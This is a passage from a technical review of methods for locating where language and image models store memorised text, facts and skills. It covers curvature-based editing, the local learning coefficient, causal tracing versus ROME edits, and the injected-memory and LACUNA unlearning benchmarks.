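Singular-value truncation reduced recitation in the 7-billion-parameter model almost as much as K-FAC did, with slightly lower perplexity. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model and the image classifier. In the 1-billion-parameter model, exact recitation of the quotations was 27.7 per cent with K-FAC and 39.6 per cent with truncation. In the image classifier, truncation raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8 per cent. Merullo and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that the two sets of components overlap because training makes a matrix respond most strongly to its most common input patterns.

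If they are right, input statistics may explain much of the result, and the gradients may add little. *AI Engram* (2026), which searches networks for memory traces, assumes that $G$ is the same in every direction, so only the activations determine the ranking. Repeating the OLMo-2 edit with this assumption would show how much the gradients contribute.

Merullo and colleagues say an advantage of their edit is that it needs no examples of memorised text, but they needed such examples to choose which layers to edit. They tried different layers and thresholds and kept the combination that best reduced recitation without too much harm to the model. They therefore arrived at layers 23 to 25 by searching for an effective edit, not from the curvature. Results on held-out quotations show that the edit works on new text, but they don't show that other layers store no memorised text.

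The components also depend on how the network's units are scaled. Suppose the gradients at two outputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, so the leading eigenvector of $G$ gives both outputs equal weight. Rescaling the first unit by a factor of 10, as described earlier, leaves the function unchanged, but the leading eigenvector now gives the first output only about a twentieth of the weight of the second. The same edit would therefore remove a different part of the function after rescaling.

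### When the second derivative is zero

Rotating the basis does not help if the loss rises in a way the Hessian does not capture. The loss $w^4$ has its minimum at $w=0$, where its second derivative is zero. The quadratic approximation there is flat, but moving the weight to 1 raises the loss by 1. A direction is degenerate if the quadratic term vanishes along it. Some degenerate directions are completely flat, while others, like this one, are nearly flat only very close to the minimum.

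Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, provides a measure that distinguishes these cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and ask how quickly their volume $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks as $\epsilon$ does. In the simplest case,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

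and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (It is unrelated to the eigenvalues above.) In general the formula also has a logarithmic factor.

| Loss | Settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $\lvert w\rvert<\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | $\lvert w\rvert<\epsilon^{1/2}/10$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | $\lvert w\rvert<\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
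| 0 | every $w$ | 0 |

Halving the permitted loss takes about $\lambda$ more bits of information about the parameters, so the coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the function constrains them. If the loss is quadratic in $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, however steep the loss is. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), $\lambda$ rises from 7 to 8.5 when a small network goes from representing five features to six, which fixes three more parameters.

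Unlike raw curvature, the coefficient does not change under rescaling. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables near the minimum.

Large networks require an estimate. Lau and colleagues add noise to the parameters while the gradient pulls them toward low loss and a penalty $\tfrac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2$ holds them near their trained values $w^*$. They then calculate

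$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\text{average loss of the noisy networks}-\text{loss at }w^*\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss limits the noise. For a quadratic loss $\tfrac12hw^2$ with no penalty, the noise has a variance of $1/(n\beta h)$. The average loss is then $1/(2n\beta)$, and the estimate is $\tfrac12$ for every positive curvature $h$, as it should be.

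With the penalty, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma/(n\beta)} ,$$

so it depends on the curvature after all. If $\gamma=200$ and $n\beta=30$, a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.07 and one with a curvature of 100 contributes about 0.47. Where the curvature is far below $\gamma/(n\beta)$, the estimate is roughly proportional to it. The penalty also depends on how the parameters are scaled, so the estimate can change under a rescaling that leaves the true coefficient the same.

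### The learning coefficient of attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used these values of $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ to compare parts of a network. They computed a weight-refined version of the coefficient by varying only the weights of one component, and a data-refined version by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code.

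They studied a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current position. They sorted the heads into types, partly by ablating each head and finding the tokens whose prediction suffered most. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so if "Mary Smith" has appeared earlier, they predict "Smith" after "Mary". Multigram heads memorise common sequences of tokens, such as set phrases. Other heads attend mainly to the previous token or the current one.

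Wang and colleagues plotted each head's weight-refined coefficient over training. Heads of the same type had similar curves, and automatic clustering recovered the types. Having only 16 heads and choosing the number of clusters by eye weakens this result, but most of the clusters also fitted three other models that the researchers trained from different starting points.

In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more sequences, while those with lower coefficients did simpler jobs, such as induction or matching brackets. The coefficient thus measured how much information a head contained more than how much the model needed that head. This is compatible with the OLMo-2 result, because memorising many sequences can constrain many directions and raise the coefficient, even if each direction has low average curvature.

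Two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on general text, but on code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the prediction, since removing the head did the most harm to the model's predictions on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues also compared the coefficient with three measures based on curvature:

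- The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, partly separated the types of head. It was less stable and missed one of the transitions between stages of training. On code it was too noisy to interpret, though they suspect that this was a problem with the calculation.
- The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which they computed only for the whole model, looked much like the Hessian trace but was noisier.
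- The rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions with non-zero curvature, has the closest theoretical link, because half the rank is a lower bound on the coefficient. In practice the results depended on an arbitrary cut-off for what counted as zero, and Wang and colleagues regard them as inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the coefficient gave the clearest picture. At the end of training, though, the Hessian trace and one form of ablation ranked the heads in a similar order to the coefficient. The penalty may partly explain this, because it makes the estimate behave like a trace along directions with low curvature. The coefficient's main advantage was in following heads over time. They say they could not have clustered the heads confidently without the whole training history, which researchers with only the finished model would not have.

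The theory behind the estimates assumes that the network is at a minimum, which is unlikely during training, and nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

Even an exact coefficient describes the network only near its trained values. In the earlier six-parameter network, the coefficient is zero for the two interchangeable spelling parameters, although ablating both destroys spelling.

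## Tests against models in which the storage location is known

In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows which weights store a fact or implement a skill, because almost any piece of training text can change almost any weight. Researchers can make the location known by choosing some weights in advance and letting a particular set of data update only those. They can then run a localisation method on the trained model and count how many of the chosen weights it finds.

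Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that weights selected by another localisation method cannot replace a known storage location, because a match would show only that the two methods agree.

### Checking a location by editing it

Researchers often edit a location and, if the behaviour changes as expected, take this as evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested how strong this evidence is, using a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,024 attention heads and a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Wang and Veitch followed an existing method for finding "truthfulness" heads. The method trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and shifts their outputs toward the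 average for true answers.

Shifting the outputs of the located heads improved the model's answers significantly more than shifting those of 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. But the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the edit, so a head with a poor classifier probably also received a poor edit. The comparison with random heads could not reveal this problem, because those heads received poor edits too.

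Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the located heads, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five also matched the edit that could use every head, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. As with the sufficient skill regions described earlier, many different locations could produce the same behaviour.

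Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared editing success with localisation one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Add noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that the model can no longer complete the fact. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
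2. Copy the internal representations from a few adjacent layers of the undamaged run into the noisy run.
3. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.462 in this example, the tracing effect is 0.5.

They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, editing one layer at a time in nine of the model's 28 layers. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work better in layers with larger tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero in most layers, and was −0.13 in layer 6, which ROME edits by default. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

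This comparison is limited because nearly every edit succeeded. In every layer except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, which left little variation for location to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, but the tracing effect still never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent.

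Boglioni and colleagues report that *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about unlearning, finding that success in removing knowledge did not depend causally on changing the parameters that localisation methods had selected.

A fact may be stored in one place and easy to change in another. Suppose the layers that store the Space Needle's location add 5 to the logit for "Seattle", and an edit to a different layer adds 9 to the logit for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the stored fact is intact. Hase and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that causal tracing shows where the model's representations carry a fact, while editing shows where one can best intervene to change the answer. Their results therefore do not refute the locations found by tracing, but for the same reason a successful edit cannot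 confirm a location.

Location may matter more if the edit has to survive a harder test. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) edited facts in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared editing layers chosen by causal tracing and similar methods with editing feed-forward layers that add information about a subject to the model's internal representation. For sports facts, they found the second group by training classifiers on each layer's activations and choosing the layers across which accuracy at predicting an athlete's sport rose quickly. Each localisation method selected the same number of parameters.

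Guo and colleagues report that edits to these fact-lookup layers were more robust when the models were tested with multiple-choice questions about the facts. When they retrained the edited models on the original answers to half of the edited facts, the original answers to the other half returned more slowly or not at all. Edits based on causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. These results are some evidence that the fact-lookup layers are a better place to change the stored information, though its true location was still unknown.

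### Injected and naturally memorised text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created models in which they knew where a sentence was stored. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of COVID-19, and language models trained on data from earlier years. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, randomly chose 1 or 0.1 per cent of the units in its feed-forward layers, and trained only those units' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence.

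They then tested how many of the chosen units each of five methods could find:

- Activations ranks units by how strongly they respond to the sentence.
- Integrated gradients adds up the effect on the prediction as a unit's activation rises from zero to its normal value.
- Zero-Out removes each unit in turn and measures the damage.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from pruning, learn a mask over all the units at once, with a penalty that favours small sets.

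All five methods did much better than chance, and the two learned masks did best. In the test with 0.1 per cent of units trained, each method could select up to 0.5 per cent of the units in each layer. Hard Concrete found more than 80 per cent of the trained units in three of four models, while a random selection would find about 0.5 per cent. But this limit was five times the number of trained units, so at least four fifths of the units in a full selection had not been trained.

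The second benchmark used text that the models had memorised during ordinary training. Chang and colleagues located the units for one passage, removed them, and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in other memorised passages. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, after they removed 0.5 per cent of the units in each layer. GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters and the Pythia model has 6.9 billion.

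| Method | GPT2-XL, target passage | GPT2-XL, other passages | Pythia, target passage | Pythia, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Overall, the methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. One measured how well they found the units trained on injected text, and the other measured how much they damaged a target passage that the model had memorized naturally. This agreement suggests that a method's success on injected text, where the trained units are known, is some evidence that it can also find the units a model needs for text it learned in the usual way.

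Only the second benchmark measures specificity. In the Pythia model, removing the units chosen by Hard Concrete harmed the target passage about four times as much as the other passages. For integrated gradients the ratio was between six and seven, but removing the units it chose did much less damage to the target. Among the other passages, those related to the target were damaged most. Removing the units for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method had chosen the wrong units or the model used the same units for related passages.

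Zero-Out was not the best method even when the test was deletion, because it directly measures only the effect of deleting single units. As described earlier, even exact measurements of single deletions do not predict the effect of removing many units together. The learned masks have an advantage because they are learned over many units at once.

The known location in the first benchmark is also only approximate. Training could change a unit's weights without making the unit necessary for the sentence, so a method might be right to leave it out. Chang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training fewer units, so that the model was less likely to memorise the sentence without using all of them. All five methods then found a larger share of the trained units.

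### Personal data confined to random weights

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, a larger test for methods that try to make a model forget personal data. They started with two OLMo language models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and used invented people with details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driving licence number. They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups.

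Each group had its own mask, a random 5 per cent of the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. The masks did not overlap. During further training, text about a person could change only the weights in the mask for that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. Mixing the two kinds of text preserved the models' general abilities, whereas Chang and colleagues had trained only on the new sentence. Boglioni and colleagues then trained only the last two layers to teach the models to answer questions about the people.

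Three groups served as the data to forget and three as the data to retain. The groups included only people whose details the model had memorised. The weights holding the data to forget were therefore known and separate from those holding the data to retain.

To measure precision, they scored each weight by how much an unlearning method had changed it. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen eligible weight outside it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two weights inside the mask change by 5 and 2, and three outside change by 4, 1 and 0. The inside weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so precision is 0.83. A method whose changes are unrelated to the mask gets about 0.5.

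They compared three existing methods with one that received the answer:

- AlphaEdit changes feed-forward matrices in a few early layers, using directions chosen to preserve other knowledge.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose the parts of the network where the data to forget and the data to retain call for different changes.
- SimNPO trains the network to give the unwanted answers lower probabilities, and pushes hardest on those it still remembers well.
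- OracleGrad receives the forget mask and changes only the weights inside it, raising the loss on the data to forget and lowering it on the data to retain.

The table shows the results of the main test, which used email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. The middle columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly after unlearning.

| Method | Data to forget | Data to retain | Precision |
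|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the unwanted answers, but its changes only slightly favoured the weights that stored them. Its precision of 0.515 is a generous figure, because Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the highest precision for each method. When they also counted the retained groups' masks as correct, SimNPO's precision rose slightly to 0.519, so its small preference was not specific to the weights holding the unwanted data.

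OracleGrad's high precision follows from its design. The precision is below 1, probably because some weights inside the mask did not change. If precision depends only on the size of each change and no weight outside the mask changes, a value of 0.915 means that about 17 per cent of the weights inside the mask did not change.

The results were similar for all four kinds of data and both models. Precision ranged from 0.500 to 0.516 for the existing methods and from 0.910 to 0.915 for OracleGrad. Knowing the location also reduced side effects in the larger model. SimNPO lowered that model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

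A method can have low precision even if it correctly identified where the data were stored. ROME, on which AlphaEdit builds, changes each weight in a matrix by the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Such a change cannot match a mask that selects scattered weights at random, however well the method chooses the rows and columns. Gradients on a single token have a similar structure, as the derivation of K-FAC showed. The masks are therefore very hard to match for any method that works with whole units or layers.

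### Bringing back the forgotten data

A method can suppress an answer without erasing it from the weights. To test for this, Boglioni and colleagues trained each edited model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised. They then prompted it 200 times and counted the people in the 100-person forget set whose details it revealed at least once.

For email addresses, MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large share of the data and SimNPO leaked less. OracleGrad leaked the least, which Boglioni and colleagues take as evidence that precise changes erase data rather than hide it. AlphaEdit's leakage is weak support for this, because the model edited with it still produced most of the unwanted tokens before the extra training.

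SimNPO was an exception for phone and driving licence numbers, where it was as resistant as OracleGrad although its precision was close to 0.5. For driving licences, the two methods leaked details of the same people, which suggests that some data are harder to remove whatever the method. MemFlex was another exception, as it leaked no phone numbers from the 7-billion-parameter model despite a precision of 0.500. Changing the right weights was therefore not necessary to pass this test, although a stronger attack might have recovered more.

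The methods also differ in how they train the model, so precision may not explain all of OracleGrad's advantage. A better control would use OracleGrad's training procedure with a random mask of the same size. If the resulting model forgot just as well but leaked more, the difference would come from the location of the changes. Wang and Veitch's results suggest that the random mask could at least suppress the answers.

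### The missing test of Fisher rankings

None of these experiments tests a ranking by Fisher information or the Hessian. Chang and colleagues ranked units with activations, gradients and learned masks, and Boglioni and colleagues measured which weights an unlearning method changed. A direct test would be to use questions about one group of people to compute the Fisher value of every eligible weight in a LACUNA model, then calculate how often weights inside that group's mask rank above weights outside it.

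Raw Fisher values would probably score close to 0.5. For single tokens, the Fisher value of the weight $W_{ij}$ is the average of $g_i^2a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is its input activation and $g_i$ is the gradient at its output. This depends on the weight's row and column but hardly at all on whether training could change that weight. A random mask contains the same mixture of rows and columns as the rest of the matrix, so Fisher values should be about equally high inside and outside it. Contrastive Fisher scores would have the same problem, since both values they compare depend on rows and columns in this way.

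Failing the test would be evidence against using a raw Fisher ranking to locate stored data. The Fisher value could still be a good measure of sensitivity, because an answer can be sensitive to weights that training did not change.

A score that includes the change has a better chance. The score that Mahdavinia and colleagues used for merging would be $\tfrac12F_{jj}\Delta_j^2$ here, where $\Delta_j$ is the change in weight $j$ since before the personal data were added. Weights inside the masks may have moved further, because the personal data changed them too. But then $\Delta_j^2$ might find the masks without any help from the Fisher value, so a fair test would include these steps:

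1. Score every weight separately for each of the six groups, using the Fisher value, the squared change, and their product.
2. Compare the weights in a group's own mask with unmasked weights, and separately with weights in the other five masks. The second comparison tests whether the score finds that group's data or just any personal data.
3. Shuffle the Fisher values within each matrix and recompute the product. If precision does not fall, the Fisher value is not helping to choose weights within a matrix.
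4. Reset the highest-scoring 5 per cent of weights to their earlier values, then measure what the model remembers about each group. Resetting the group's true mask would show the best result to expect.

The first-order product $g_j\Delta_j$ from the search for skill regions would be a useful alternative to test, with $g_j$ redefined as the average slope of the group's loss before the personal data were added. Training moves a weight against the slope of the loss on the data that update it, so this product should tend to be negative inside the group's own mask. It could therefore distinguish one group's mask from another's, which the squared change alone cannot do.

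Masks made of whole units would give a fairer test of Fisher information, because the selected rows and columns would then differ from the rest. Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole attention heads and feed-forward units, and found that the models memorised personal data about as well as with scattered masks. They chose scattered masks because these require no assumptions about the network's architecture.

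A high score on such a test would show only that a method can find data that training had confined to randomly chosen weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training, which has no such restriction, may not store memories in a small set of weights. Their models memorised less with masks than without them, and masks covering 1 or 2 per cent of the weights were too small to be useful. A phone number is also a simpler target than a capability such as arithmetic, which may use weights that many other tasks need. To check whether a result carries over to ordinary training, researchers could follow Chang and colleagues and test whether the scores that best locate injected data also allow the most selective ablation of what a model learned without such restrictions.
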